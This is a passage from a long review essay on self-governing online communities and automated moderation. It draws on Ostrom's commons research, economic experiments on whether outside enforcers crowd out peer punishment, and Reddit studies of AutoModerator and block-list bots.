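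About a dozen moderators enforced the rules strictly and used a private subreddit to agree on a consistent approach. Ordinary members downvoted comments that broke the illusion until Reddit hid them, and reported others to the moderators. One member who never wrote stories or comments described joining others in downvoting a bad comment to make it disappear. AutoModerator handled many simple violations, and another tool limited each author to one story a day.

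This fits Ostrom's account fairly well. Voting and reporting took members almost no effort, members broadly agreed on what made a good story, and several people described the moderators as fair and legitimate. The case also shows that members can keep enforcing a norm alongside a bot. The interviews can't show how much each of these factors contributed, or whether members would have reported more without AutoModerator.

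Strict enforcement also annoyed some established users. After the influx, the moderators tightened a rule that stories must be believable so that it explicitly barred demons and vampires, and one writer contributed less as a result. Kiene and colleagues found only one self-described former member, so the interviews may have missed people who left because of the changes.

Frey and Sumner (2018) made a much larger comparison in *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities*. They queried 370,000 servers for the video game Minecraft between 2014 and 2016. Amateurs run most of these servers, and each one hosts its own community. The researchers excluded servers that had disconnected, closed within a month or failed to report their rules, which left 5,216.

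Administrators govern by installing plugins, small programs that enforce rules automatically. One protects players' belongings from theft. Another, LogBlock, keeps a public history of the objects in the game so players can see who changed what. Frey and Sumner counted each server's plugins and measured its success by the number of players who came back every week for at least four weeks. The typical community was small, and the median lifespan was eight weeks.

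Among larger servers, those with more plugins tended to have larger core groups. So did those whose plugins covered more kinds of problem, although this second relationship disappeared when the analysis included all the measures together. On small servers, success had no clear connection with the number of rules. The results suggest that automated rules can accompany a loyal membership when the community's own administrator chooses them, but a growing core group could also lead an administrator to install more plugins. The study didn't measure whether players also corrected one another.

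Larger servers also relied more on plugins that increased the administrator's power. Frey and Sumner suggested that players prefer strong administrators because they can easily leave bad ones. But these plugins did not predict success on servers of any size, so the evidence for that preference is weaker than the evidence on the number of rules.

### Attention is not water

The comparison with villages is limited because reading a post doesn't use it up the way irrigating a field uses up water. Frey and Sumner's category of "public bads" describes spam and abuse better. Like pollution, they are easy to produce and hard to clean up, and they affect everyone.

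This reduces what each member personally gains from monitoring. A Valencian farmer who didn't watch the canal could lose a turn at the water, but a member of the home-repair forum who ignores an advertisement loses only a few seconds, and so has little reason to report it. Kiene and colleagues cite earlier research finding that members moderate too little on Reddit as a whole. NoSleep may be an exception because a single sceptical comment spoils the story for the reader.

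Villagers also expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, which gave them a strong reason to protect both the commons and their reputations. Many online members use pseudonyms and can leave at any time, but this need not rule out cooperation. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that isolated, anonymous people in laboratory experiments take too much from a shared resource, but take less once they can talk to one another. Communities that discuss their rules may therefore cooperate even without the other advantages of village life.

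### Fiefdoms or a federation?

A more basic objection is that most online communities never governed themselves in Ostrom's sense. In the essay *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), the media scholar Nathan Schneider compares them with a neighbourhood garden club that has made decisions under its eight pages of bylaws since the 1960s. Online groups usually have founders and administrators with almost unlimited power, whom members can't vote out.

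Schneider calls the habit "implicit feudalism" and traces it to early bulletin boards, which often ran on a computer in the administrator's home. Members can leave, but that is hard if the people they want to talk to stay. Wikipedia and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system, are exceptions that took extensive planning and custom software. In *Governable Spaces* (2024), Schneider blames the tools more than the people, arguing that the design of social media makes autocracy easy and self-government hard. Schneider's essay *Admins, Mods, and Benevolent Dictators for Life* suggests that these communities may teach users to distrust their own ability to govern.

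If that objection is right, members never had a vote on the rules, so a filter can't take one away. It can still take away the votes, replies and reports they use to enforce rules that somebody else wrote.

The villages Ostrom studied were not fully democratic. In Alicante, farmers needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the irrigation assembly, while 63% of farms covered less than one hectare. Some Japanese villages restricted political rights to a minority of households. These systems lasted anyway, which suggests that compliance may depend less on equal votes than on having officials who live under the same rules and answer to at least some of the people they police. A volunteer moderator is closer to such an official than a company's classifier is.

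*The Federalists of the Internet?* (Marrazzo, 2023) gives a more favourable account of Reddit, comparing the company to the US national government and subreddits to the states. In 2021, the sitewide policy had eight rules in under 250 words, while the humour forum r/funny added ten of its own in more than 1,600. Members can push back when moderators overreach. When the moderators of r/politics banned a list of websites for "bad journalism", users objected until the moderators apologised and lifted the bans. A council of more than fifty moderators also advises the company.

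Members who lose such an argument can start a rival subreddit, and Marrazzo argues that this threat restrains moderators. This accountability is weaker than the kind Ostrom described, because it depends on enough people moving together. Marrazzo acknowledges that leaving has drawbacks and criticises Reddit for giving moderators too little help with hate speech. The analogy between subreddits and American states is also imperfect, because Reddit can dismiss moderators but a president can't dismiss a state governor.

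Marrazzo also assumed that people would make most moderation decisions, with AI flagging posts for them, but automated tools now carry out most removals on the moderators' side. The right to leave gives members some protection against a community's own filter, because moderators of a rival subreddit can write different AutoModerator rules. But leaving doesn't protect them from the company's classifiers, which apply the same sitewide policy in every subreddit.

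## Do people sanction each other less when an outside enforcer steps in?

In the villages Ostrom studied, enforcement was reliable and the villagers controlled it. To separate the effects of reliability and control, economists have given some groups an outside enforcer, mostly in experiments with students and once with Colombian villagers. While the enforcer was there, people punished one another somewhat less but usually cooperated more. After the enforcer left, they often cooperated less than groups that had never had one.

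### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each player earns more by keeping their money but the group earns most if everyone contributes. In a common version, four strangers each get 20 tokens and decide, without talking, how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project pays every player 0.4 tokens, so the contributor gets back only 0.4 while the group gets 1.6 in total.

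In many versions, the players then see what everyone contributed and can punish one another. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the player who receives it.

| | One player earns | Each of the other three earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes 20 tokens | 32 | 32 |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 |
| One player keeps everything and the others contribute 20 | 44 | 24 |
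| The same, but each of the others gives the free-rider 2 points | 26 | 22 |

A free-rider, someone who lets the others pay for the project, does best if nobody punishes. Six punishment points take away 18 tokens, which leaves the free-rider worse off than a contributor in a fully cooperative group. But each punisher gives up 2 tokens for a benefit the whole group shares, and would do better to leave the punishing to someone else. Ostrom's farmers faced the same problem when they caught a water thief. Purely selfish players in a one-round game would never punish, so nobody would fear punishment and nobody would contribute.

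Kamei, Putterman and Tyran (2011) report in *State or Nature?* that most players in earlier experiments punished someone at least once, and that the average player punished on between a fifth and a third of opportunities.

### A mild fine in Bonn

In March 2009, 96 students in Bonn played this game in an experiment reported in *The Interaction of Legal and Social Norm Enforcement* (Kube and Traxler, 2010). Each student played once with only peer punishment and once with a central fine as well. Half played with the fine first, and nobody learned any results until the end.

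After the players had contributed and punished each other, each had a 1 in 8 chance of being checked, and anyone caught keeping tokens was fined 1.2 tokens for each one kept. The expected fine was 0.15 tokens per token kept, while contributing a token cost 0.6, so a selfish player would still have kept everything. Kube and Traxler chose a mild fine because most people obey many real laws despite low detection rates and small penalties.

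A fine that raises contributions leaves less to punish, so counting punishment points would not show whether people had become less willing to punish. The researchers therefore showed each player eleven sets of contributions by the other three, one real and ten made up. The player decided how many points to give in each without knowing which one would count. Comparing the answers to the made-up sets holds the offences constant, much like measuring the share of visible violations that forum members report.

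Kube and Traxler predicted that the fine would weaken the urge to punish. Their argument relies on inequality aversion, the idea that people dislike earning less than others. All four players get the same amount from the project, so their earnings before any punishment differ only by what they kept. If one player contributes *a* tokens and another contributes a smaller number, *b*, the second player is ahead by *a* − *b*. The fine reduces that lead. With a chance *p* of a check and a rate *s*, the expected lead is

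(*a* − *b*)(1 − *ps*).

The fine cuts the earnings gap between a player who contributed all 20 tokens and a complete free-rider from 20 to 20 × (1 − 0.15) = 17. If people punish because they resent that gap, they should punish less when it shrinks.

Some legal theorists would expect people to sanction each other more when an outside enforcer steps in. On their view, people learn from a law what counts as bad conduct, which should encourage them to punish anyone who breaks it.

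The results lean towards crowding out, but the evidence is not strong. Among students playing their first game, those without the fine gave each of the other players an average of 0.84 punishment points in the made-up sets, while those with it gave 0.69, or 18% fewer. A gap at least this large would appear about half the time if the fine had no effect (*p* = 0.528). Many of the sets gave players little reason to punish anyone, which may have hidden an effect. After controlling for how much each player had contributed, the researchers estimated that the fine reduced punishment by about 0.28 points, roughly the extra punishment a player would get for holding back four more tokens. This result was significant only at the 10% level.

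The effect on contributions was much clearer. They rose 28%, from 11.8 tokens to 15.1. Kube and Traxler explain that this could happen even though people punished less because the fine lowered punishment by a similar amount for small and large offences. Each extra token a player held back therefore still brought about as much additional punishment as before. A player who contributed one more token avoided about 0.06 punishment points from each of the three others, which saved 0.54 tokens at 3 tokens a point. Together with the 0.4 from the project, this made 0.94 tokens, just short of the one token it cost. The fine added 0.15 and brought the total to 1.09, making contributing slightly profitable, which neither kind of punishment was strong enough to do alone.

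This pattern only partly fits the inequality argument. If people punished in proportion to the gap in earnings, the fine should have caused a 15% drop in the extra punishment for each token held back, but the researchers found no such change.

With the fine, players also gave 57% fewer punishment points in response to real contributions, partly because there was less free-riding to punish. Average earnings rose from 18.59 tokens to 24.65, a 33% gain before counting the cost of running the fine. Without the fine, players ended up with less than the 20 tokens they started with, because giving and receiving punishment cost them 8.51 tokens each.

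### Why a smaller gap might mean less anger

A central authority can also shrink the gap by rewarding contributors. Fuster and Meier (2010), in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, did this with 136 participants at Harvard, mostly undergraduates. Some groups received a virtual lottery ticket, worth 0.2 tokens on average, for every token contributed. This cut the cost of contributing a token from 0.6 to 0.4 tokens.

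The researchers set out three explanations of why people punish free-riders, each with a different prediction:

- People may punish selfishness. A reward should then increase punishment, because refusing to contribute is more selfish when contributing is cheap.
- They may punish harm. A reward should then make no difference, because the free-rider does just as much damage to the group.
- They may resent the free-rider's higher earnings. A reward should then reduce punishment, because contributors are less far behind.

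Everyone played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. In the first six, contributions averaged 10.3 tokens with tickets and 6.0 without. Once players could punish each other, the tickets made almost no difference, and contributions averaged 15.0 tokens with tickets and 14.2 without. Players who contributed less than the rest of their group received an average of 2.59 punishment points with tickets and 4.34 without, which supports the explanation based on earnings.

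Fuster and Meier doubted that players punished less because they had learned that it did little good, since the difference was already there in the first round with punishment, before anyone could have seen how free-riders reacted.

In Fuster and Meier's experiment, players with tickets punished less harshly but about as often. They punished free-riders in 71% of cases, compared with 76% without tickets, and this difference could be due to chance. Most peer sanctions online have a fixed severity, because a member either downvotes a post or doesn't. Someone who is a little less annoyed may still downvote or report, so counts of these actions could miss this kind of crowding out.

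Free-riders also raised their contributions less in the next round when there were tickets, by 2.02 tokens compared with 3.91 without them. A punishment point had about the same effect in both cases. The difference was that only free-riders without tickets moved towards what the rest of the group was contributing. Fuster and Meier suggest that free-riders may have thought the others were contributing only to win the lottery. In Bicchieri's terms, they could still see that others complied, but they could no longer tell from this what others thought people ought to do. The same could happen in a filtered forum.

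Fuster and Meier's experiment rewarded good behaviour, whereas automated moderation mostly penalises bad behaviour. They suggested fines as a subject for further research.

### When the enforcer leaves

Software breaks and communities change their settings, so it matters whether people go back to enforcing a norm when an outside enforcer is gone. In Bonn, the students who started with the fine didn't sanction each other more after it was removed. They gave each other 0.69 points on average while it was in place and 0.53 afterwards, and their contributions fell from 15.1 tokens to 13.1. Kube and Traxler suggest that people who have handed part of the job to a central authority may be less willing to take it back.

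People may simply have punished less the second time they played. The students who played in the opposite order also punished less in their second game, which added a fine, down from 0.84 points to 0.70. Punishment dropped by about the same amount in both orders.

Romaniuc, Farrow, Ibanez and colleagues (2016), in *The perils of government enforcement*, gave people longer to get used to an enforcer. Their 156 participants in Montpellier stayed in the same groups of four for three blocks of ten rounds. The first block had no enforcement. Later blocks added a computer that deducted 0.3 tokens for every token a player held back, disapproval points from 0 to 10 that players could send one another, or both. The deduction was too small to make contributing profitable. The disapproval points had no effect on earnings, so they resemble downvotes more closely than the punishment points in Bonn do.

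Disapproval alone raised average contributions from 5.36 tokens to 8.45. In the third block, groups that kept using only disapproval contributed 9.31 tokens on average, and groups that also gained the computer's deduction contributed 11.56. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but contributions held steady over the ten rounds in the groups with both.

Removing the deduction had a much larger effect. Groups that had both kinds of enforcement in the second block and only disapproval in the third contributed an average of 3.81 tokens, compared with 9.31 for groups that had only ever used disapproval.

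Groups that had lost the deduction sent more disapproval points than groups that had never had it, although they also had more low contributions to disapprove of. In groups that had never had the deduction, below-average contributors gave more in the next round when they received more disapproval, but disapproval made no difference to those in groups that had lost it.

Romaniuc and colleagues suggest that the deduction had signaled that contributing was the right thing to do, and that this signal was lost when the deduction was removed. Low contributors may also have felt that their critics no longer had an authority's support. The experiment didn't measure these beliefs and had only 39 groups across all its conditions, so the explanation is less certain than the drop in contributions.

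If the same thing happened in a forum, members would still downvote advertisements after a filter broke, but advertisers would ignore the downvotes. Counting downvotes would then not show that the norm was failing.

*Weak and Strong Formal Institutions in Resolving Social Dilemmas* (Mekvabishvili, 2023) tested whether a stricter enforcer does more lasting damage, using an online game with participants in Georgia, most of them students at Tbilisi State University. In the first ten rounds, a computer checked players 90% of the time. Players caught holding anything back could be fined twice that amount, with a 90% chance of a fine in one set of groups and a 10% chance in another. A control set played ten rounds without checks or fines.

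| | Rounds with checks | Next ten rounds, without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of a fine | 18.5 tokens | 8.6 tokens |
| 10% chance of a fine | 16.4 tokens | 9.3 tokens |

The control groups contributed 14.1 tokens on average. In the groups with a 10% chance, the computer never fined anyone, so checks and the threat of a fine were enough to raise contributions, though they slipped after the fourth round. After the checks stopped, both sets of groups contributed much less than the control groups had.

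Mekvabishvili argues that while an enforcer is present, people can't find out who is willing to cooperate, because they attribute everyone's good behaviour to the fines. But the control groups played only ten rounds, so the study compares their first ten rounds with the other groups' second ten. This comparison is flawed because contributions in these games usually decline with repetition. Players also couldn't punish one another, so the result concerns willingness to cooperate rather than willingness to sanction.

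Other research has found that good effects can last. Mekvabishvili describes an experiment by Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand in which people who had played under effective central punishment were more generous afterwards when deciding how much money to give a stranger. Engl, Riedl and Weber also found that enforcing cooperation in one setting improved behaviour in another. According to Romaniuc and colleagues, however, Stagnaro's team found no change in people's own willingness to enforce the norm. People can become kinder under a good enforcer without becoming more willing to correct others, which a community that relies on reports and replies also needs.

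### Firewood in Colombia

Weak enforcement may do harm even while it lasts. In *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out*, Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (1999) worked with 112 villagers in three parts of Colombia where people depend on local forests. Groups of eight played a game in which each person chose how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend collecting firewood. Firewood brought in income, but collecting it caused soil erosion that spoiled everyone's water. The group earned most if each person spent one month collecting. If everyone acted selfishly, each would spend six, and the group would earn only about 24% as much.

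The villagers were less selfish than that. In the first stage, when they could neither talk nor punish, they averaged a little over four months.

The researchers then gave five of the groups an official limit of one month. Each person had a 1 in 16 chance of being audited each round, with a penalty of 100 points for every month over the limit. The other nine groups had no limit but could talk for three minutes between rounds.

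Under the limit, average firewood collection fell to 2.6 months in the first three rounds but rose to 4.13 in the last three, about where it had started. In the groups that talked, the average fell from 4.39 months to 3.53 and stayed low. By the end, the groups that talked were earning about 26% more.

Cardenas and colleagues argue that the limit made people more selfish. They compared each choice with the one that would have earned that person the most, given what the others did. Before the limit, villagers collected firewood for 3.53 months less than the selfish choice. In the last three rounds under the limit, the difference was 1.66 months. One of the five groups instead became far more cooperative, and without that group the difference was 0.39 months. With so few groups, the average depends heavily on the mix of groups in the sample.

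People learned who had been audited but not who had paid a penalty, so the audits gave them little evidence that anyone enforced the limit. They also could not punish each other. In Montpellier, by contrast, a mild deduction kept contributions steady when players could also express disapproval. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that a weak outside rule may work better when members can help enforce it. The Bonn game had only one round, so it can't show whether a fine loses its effect over time.

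### Central punishment and the right to choose it

Peer punishment has problems that a central enforcer can avoid. Kamei and colleagues point out that people can't be sure who will punish or when, and that peers often punish the wrong person. In earlier experiments, players sometimes punished those who had contributed the most. More than half of these cases came in the round after the punisher had been punished, which suggests that players were retaliating without knowing who had punished them. The false accusations of AI use on r/AskHistorians were a different kind of mistake, but they also targeted some of the people the community most wanted to keep.

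Formal fines are more predictable than peer punishment, and selfish voters should prefer them if the gains exceed the cost. Kamei and colleagues tested this with students at Brown University in groups of five, which voted several times on whether to use formal fines or peer punishment. Groups that chose fines also voted on which behaviour to fine and how heavily. Full cooperation would earn each person 20 points more per round than no cooperation. The fines had no running cost for some groups and cost each member 5 points a round in others.

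Fines were popular when they were free to run. When they cost 5 points, a quarter of the possible gain, most players voted for peer punishment instead. This was often more efficient, because players used peer punishment better than the theory predicted, especially when they had voted for it. Members may infer from a vote to allow punishment that others will punish free-riders and approve of those who do.

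Voting can make fines more effective. Kamei and colleagues describe an experiment by Tyran and Feld in which about 60% of the groups that had the choice adopted a fine too small to make contributing profitable. These groups did better than groups on which the experimenters imposed the same fine. The difference might arise only because cooperative groups are more likely to vote for fines. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman used a design meant to rule this out and still found that the vote itself improved cooperation.

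Communities can have more or less say in automated moderation. In a companion experiment to the one at Brown, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran let groups vote only for or against schemes the researchers had already designed, much as a Discord server decides whether to switch on the company's word lists. The groups at Brown had more control, like subreddit moderators who write their own AutoModerator rules, except that every group member had a vote. The benefits of voting may therefore not extend to ordinary subreddit members.

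These experiments give some support to both readings of Ostrom. People cooperate under an enforcer they didn't choose if it is reliable and stays in place. But they cooperate more readily under rules they chose themselves, and the experiments on removal suggest an imposed enforcer can leave a group less able to manage without it.

### From a group of four to a forum

In the Bonn, Montpellier and Tbilisi experiments, the penalty followed a fixed rule and no person judged the case, much as in automated moderation. The results may therefore apply better to a keyword filter than to a human moderator, who can explain a decision or let someone off.

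The most important difference between the punishment experiments and automated moderation is that players always saw what the others had contributed, even when a fine was in place, while community members don't see the offences that a silent filter removes. The experiments therefore test only whether an enforcer makes people less motivated to sanction, not what happens when it also removes their opportunity to do so.

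Xiao and Houser, cited by Romaniuc and colleagues, found that central punishment strengthened cooperation norms, especially when it was public. A filter that removes posts without a notice lacks this advantage.

Players also had no doubt about what the rule meant, and the enforcer never fined a full contributor by mistake. Kube and Traxler thought this clarity might explain why the fine didn't encourage people to punish more. Where people disagree about what is acceptable, a formal rule could help them agree on what to punish. Online rules are often ambiguous, so crowding in may be more likely online than it was in Bonn. Mistaken removals could have the opposite effect if they make members doubt the rule.

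Money and group size make it harder to say how large the effects would be online. A free-rider in a group of four visibly costs the other three money, which gives them more reason to act than a forum member has when an advertisement appears. Members of a large subreddit can also more easily assume that someone else will report it. On the other hand, a downvote takes almost no effort, whereas a punishment point in Bonn cost the punisher a token. The Montpellier points were free, but players in a group of four knew that any disapproval came from one of only three people.

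Another limitation is that the sessions were short, at about an hour in Bonn and up to two in Montpellier. A moderator may spend years in a subreddit and care about its reputation, while many visitors see it only once. Most participants in the experiments were students who couldn't leave their group or talk to it. Forum members can do both, and in Colombia a few minutes of talk increased cooperation more than the official limit did.

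### When the enforcer is an AI

Participants in these games may not have seen the computer itself as an enforcer. Romaniuc and colleagues had it apply the deduction because they expected people to see the experimenter behind it as a legitimate authority. An AI system that reads a post and decides whether it breaks a rule is different, because people may wonder whether it understood the post.

Research on cooperation with machines gives some indirect evidence. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, review experiments in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial and feel less guilty about exploiting it. In one experiment, bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when the researchers told people they were playing with a bot. If people also feel less guilty about evading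 an automated enforcer, some may treat getting past a filter as a game, though this is a guess because partners and enforcers play different roles.

The review describes work by Makovi and colleagues (2025) showing that rewards and punishments can reduce people's bias against partners they assume to be machines. Here, too, the machine was the partner in the game and did not decide the penalties.

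A study by Shirado and colleagues (2023) looks more directly at how automation affects relations between people. Pairs of participants remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other over repeated rounds, some with automatic help in braking or steering. The researchers tracked how drivers returned each other's concessions, including after the help was switched off, and found effects that measuring only immediate performance would have missed. The software never penalised anyone, so the parallel with moderation is loose, but the same design could test what people do when a filter that hides rule-breaking is switched on and later removed.

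## What do moderators and members do after a bot arrives on Reddit?

Reddit's volunteer moderators choose their own enforcement bots, unlike the players in most of the economists' games. The most detailed study of what happens next found that moderators of large subreddits did more visible enforcement after a bot arrived, while moderators of small subreddits with few written rules did less. Researchers know much less about how ordinary members respond.

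### Dating a bot's arrival

*Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation* (He, Hong and Raghu, 2024) examines 156 subreddits that adopted AutoModerator in 2013 or 2014. An earlier version, which gives the method and estimates in detail, is a chapter of lead researcher Qinglai He's doctoral dissertation, *Online Platform Policy and User Engagement* (2021).

The researchers used the date of AutoModerator's first public comment in a subreddit as the date the subreddit adopted it. They identified human moderators by the "mod" label that Reddit shows beside their comments, and collected what those moderators wrote over the two years.

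Two graduate students then sorted 1,017 of the comments by hand, and the researchers used these to train a language model to sort the rest. Policing comments enforced a rule, for example by announcing that the moderator had removed a repost. Explanations gave the reason for a decision, and suggestions told authors what to do instead. Casual talk was ordinary conversation, such as praise for a photograph of Iceland. A comment could count as policing, explanation and suggestion at once. The model sorted between 92.5% and 97.3% of comments correctly, depending on the category.

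To estimate the bot's effect, the researchers compared subreddits that had adopted it with those that still relied entirely on people. In simplified form, their equation is

log(1 + *Y*) = *β* × *After* + controls + subreddit effect + month effect,

where *Y* is the number of comments of one kind that a subreddit's moderators wrote in a month, and *After* is 1 once the bot has arrived and 0 before. The subreddit effect accounts for lasting differences between communities, and the month effect for changes across the whole site. The controls are the number of active moderators and the number of comments by members. What remains, *β*, is roughly the proportional change that came with the bot.

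Suppose that policing comments rise by 30% in the home-repair forum after it adopts AutoModerator, and by 10% over the same months in forums without it. The method would attribute an increase of a little under 20% to the bot.

### More policing, mostly in large communities

The published paper, *Platform Governance with Algorithm-Based Content Moderation*, reports a 20.9% increase in policing, particularly over subjective rules. The 2022 conference version, *The Effects of Machine-powered Platform Governance*, reported a 20.2% increase in policing and a 14.9% increase in supportive activity. The published abstract reports extra explanations and suggestions only in larger communities.

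The narrower claim is safer, given the dissertation's estimates. The 14.9% refers to explanations alone and is significant only at the 10% level. Suggestions rose by about 7%, which could easily be chance. The total number of comments about moderation didn't change detectably either, so moderators may have put more policing into their comments without writing many more of them.

The numbers are also small. Moderators in an average subreddit wrote 64 policing comments a month, so a 20% rise means about 13 more. One comment could fall into several categories, so adding the increases in policing and explanation would count some comments twice.

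Qinglai He examined 95 of the subreddits for six months before and after adoption and found that only the increase in policing lasted. Explanations and suggestions rose most in the first few months and then fell back, and casual talk followed a similar course. This matters for norms because members learn more from a moderator who explains a rule than from one who only enforces it.

Different kinds of community also had opposite results, which the averages don't show. The dissertation divides the subreddits by size and by the number of rules they had posted. The table converts the dissertation's estimates into approximate percentage changes after AutoModerator arrived.

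| Subreddit | Policing | Explanations | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, few rules | −20% | −25% | −25% |
| Small, many rules | +24% | +19% | +12% |
| Large, few rules | +21% | +13% | +3% |
| Large, many rules | +87% | +79% | +56% |

Every row except the top one combines several uncertain estimates, so those figures are rough. The declines in the top row are statistically significant and match the displacement prediction. They don't establish that moderators became less willing to enforce the rules, because in a small forum with two simple rules, a bot may catch almost every violation and leave moderators with little to do.

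Moderators may also have made less casual conversation. An early version of the research, *Machine-assisted Regulation, Online Participation and Human Moderation* (He, Hong and Santanam, 2020), concluded that automation strengthened volunteers' role as moderators but weakened their role as members. In Qinglai He's dissertation, moderators' casual talk fell by about 18% in small subreddits with few rules. He interpreted this as a general decline because size and rules made no statistically significant difference, but the estimates for large communities are close to zero. If moderators do talk less with members, they are a little less like Ostrom's monitors, who lived among the people they monitored.

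### Why a bot might make moderators do more

The simplest explanation is that moderators spend the time they save on harder cases. Qinglai He, who was a moderator of r/dataisbeautiful, a forum for charts and maps, said in an interview with Becker (2022), in *Man or Machine?*, that its most important rule was that every visualisation be of high quality. The moderators mostly judged this themselves because a bot couldn't. A bot that removes obvious violations gives them more time to apply such rules, which fits the finding that policing grew most over subjective rules.

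The work may also become more bearable if a bot removes some of the abuse before moderators see it. The published paper found that subreddits were better at keeping their volunteers after adopting bots.

The dissertation argues that a detailed list of rules makes moderators' duties clearer and gives them something to point to when a member objects. This could explain why policing grew most in communities that had posted more rules, although those communities may simply have moderators who are more committed.

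A less flattering explanation is that moderators write more policing comments only because the posts AutoModerator puts in their queue include violations they used to miss.

Wright (2022) observes in *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale* that much of the research treats moderation as a series of decisions and judges algorithms by their accuracy. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal a change in what moderators look at. A moderator of the home-repair forum who once read every new thread might now start with the queue, which contains posts matching phrases the moderators chose months ago. An advertisement that avoids those phrases could get less attention than before, even if the bot is right about every post it flags.

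The bot also creates work for moderators. They have to learn the technical skills to run it, change its settings when the community's rules change, and regularly reverse its mistakes, according to the dissertation's summary of Jhaver and colleagues' 2019 study of AutoModerator, which drew on interviews. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* (2022), a study of moderators' logs, reports from the same line of research that some moderators prefer a bot that catches too much to one that misses things. That preference leaves them with more mistakes to correct.

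A fairly accurate rule can still save moderators no time. In a hypothetical week, a rule in the home-repair forum removes 100 posts, 90 of them correctly. If removing a post by hand takes 30 seconds, those 90 removals save the moderators 45 minutes. If members complain about all ten wrong removals, and each case takes five minutes to settle, the moderators spend 50 minutes on complaints.

Most of this maintenance produces no public comments, so the 156-subreddit study would not count it. Moderators may therefore work more than the estimates suggest and spend part of the extra time on the bot instead of on members.

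### Communities choose when to adopt

Moderators decide when to bring in a bot, and they may do so just when their workload is about to grow. If a popular video sends thousands of newcomers to the home-repair forum, the moderators might set up AutoModerator that month and also remove more posts and explain the rules more often. In a simple before-and-after comparison, this extra work would look like an effect of the bot, even though the newcomers caused it.

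The kind of newcomer matters as well as the number. Guo and Caine (2025) found that posts from "throwaway" accounts, which people use to stay anonymous, are more likely to break rules (*Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*). When a subreddit begins to attract these accounts, it has more reason to adopt a bot and its moderators have more to do. Controlling for the number of comments, as He et al. did, wouldn't account for this change in who is posting.

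*Post Approvals in Online Communities* (2022) studied a Facebook Groups setting that holds members' posts until someone approves them. The researchers looked at what changed in groups before they turned the setting on, then matched these groups with similar ones that left it off. Comments, reactions and time spent fell after groups adopted the setting, but they fell less than in the matched groups. Without that comparison, the setting might have seemed to drive members away.

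The Reddit researchers made similar checks and found that, in the six months before adoption, moderators' activity did not differ significantly from its level in the last month. This is evidence against a long build-up in activity, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change, such as a new head moderator installing the bot and starting to enforce the rules strictly in the same week.

Qinglai He also interviewed 15 long-serving moderators, who said that their work had always been voluntary and that adopting the bot had not been part of a larger plan. One said that "nothing changed" in their duties, except that they had more time to review posts. These interviews may miss moderators who lost interest after the bot took over, because they would be harder to find.

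All 156 subreddits had adopted the bot by the end of 2014, so the last months had almost no subreddits without it for comparison. The equation also holds the number of active moderators constant, so if bots help communities keep their volunteers, as the published paper found, the estimate leaves out the enforcement those extra volunteers provide.

Public comments are an incomplete record too. *All That's Happening behind the Scenes* found that moderators' work leaves few traces in public data, and that in one subreddit AutoModerator removed about nine in ten submitted comments. A subreddit could have used the bot silently for months before the bot's first public comment, so an adoption date based on that comment would be too late. A moderator who starts publicly explaining each removal would seem to be enforcing more, even if the number of removals stayed the same.

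The findings also describe AutoModerator before Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. According to *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the company also introduced its first formal content policy in 2015 and began to improve moderators' queues and logs. The number of removed posts and comments changed at about the same time. Moderators now also work with language models and a much larger volume of company removals, neither of which the study covers.

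### A bot that blocks people

AutoModerator mostly judges posts, whereas a block-list bot keeps out the accounts on a list, whatever they might have gone on to write. Nguyen, Rai and Maruping (2024), in *Understanding the Unintended Effects of Human-Machine Moderation in Addressing Harassment*, studied Reddit communities that used this kind of bot alongside human moderators. They expected three side effects:

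- an emboldening effect, in which members of the protected community harass outsiders more;
- a disengaging effect, in which the community's membership declines;
- a spillover effect, in which harassment increases in neighbouring communities that discuss the same topic.

The predictions draw on research into how people sort others into insiders and outsiders and seek out views like their own. A list of banned outsiders may make that division more obvious to members.

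Nguyen and colleagues scored 4 million comments for harassment with Detoxify, a program based on a language model. They then used Bayesian structural time series, a method that learns the pattern in a series of measurements before an event and forecasts how it would have continued without the event. The estimated effect at time *t* is

effect(*t*) = observed(*t*) − forecast(*t*).

If the model forecast 50,000 members for a month and the community had 47,000, the estimated effect would be a loss of 3,000. The method also gives a range of uncertainty, which usually widens as the forecast extends further ahead.

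This analysis found evidence of both disengagement and spillover. To test for emboldening, the researchers identified the targets of hostile comments with a program that sorts text into topics using chosen keywords. They compared average harassment of outsiders before and after the bot arrived, and used regression discontinuity to look for a sudden jump at the date of arrival. The paper's abstract describes these tests but gives no results, so emboldening is best treated as a prediction.

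A forecast like this assumes that nothing else important changed when the bot arrived. But communities probably adopt block lists when they are under attack, and an attack could itself drive members away and spread to neighbouring communities. The spillover result is still plausible, because someone who can't post in one community can easily move to another on the same topic. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which bans and quarantines often moved harmful behaviour elsewhere without ending it.

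Spillover would also affect the study of 156 subreddits. If people whose posts AutoModerator removed moved to the comparison subreddits, which had no bot, moderators there would have had more policing to do, and the study would have underestimated how much the bot increased policing. This bias could be small, because AutoModerator's keyword rules may drive fewer people to other subreddits than a block list does.

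### What these studies reveal about ordinary members

The disengagement that Nguyen and colleagues found could weaken community enforcement because fewer people would be left to report posts or answer rule-breakers, even if they were as willing as ever to do so. By contrast, He, Hong and Santanam found that members of their 161 subreddits took part more after automated moderation began. The kind of bot may explain the difference, since removing spam makes a forum more pleasant to use, while a block list shuts some people out. Neither result shows whether members enforced the rules.

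The dissertation did not measure how often members corrected others, although it had the data. The researchers collected members' comments, an average of about 89,000 a month in each subreddit, but used only the total, to control for how busy the community was. They did not apply the model that recognised policing in moderators' comments to members' comments. If even one member comment in a thousand corrected somebody, members would have written about 89 such comments a month, more than the 64 policing comments that moderators wrote. A 20% fall in members' corrections would then have cancelled out the moderators' extra policing, and the study would not have detected it.

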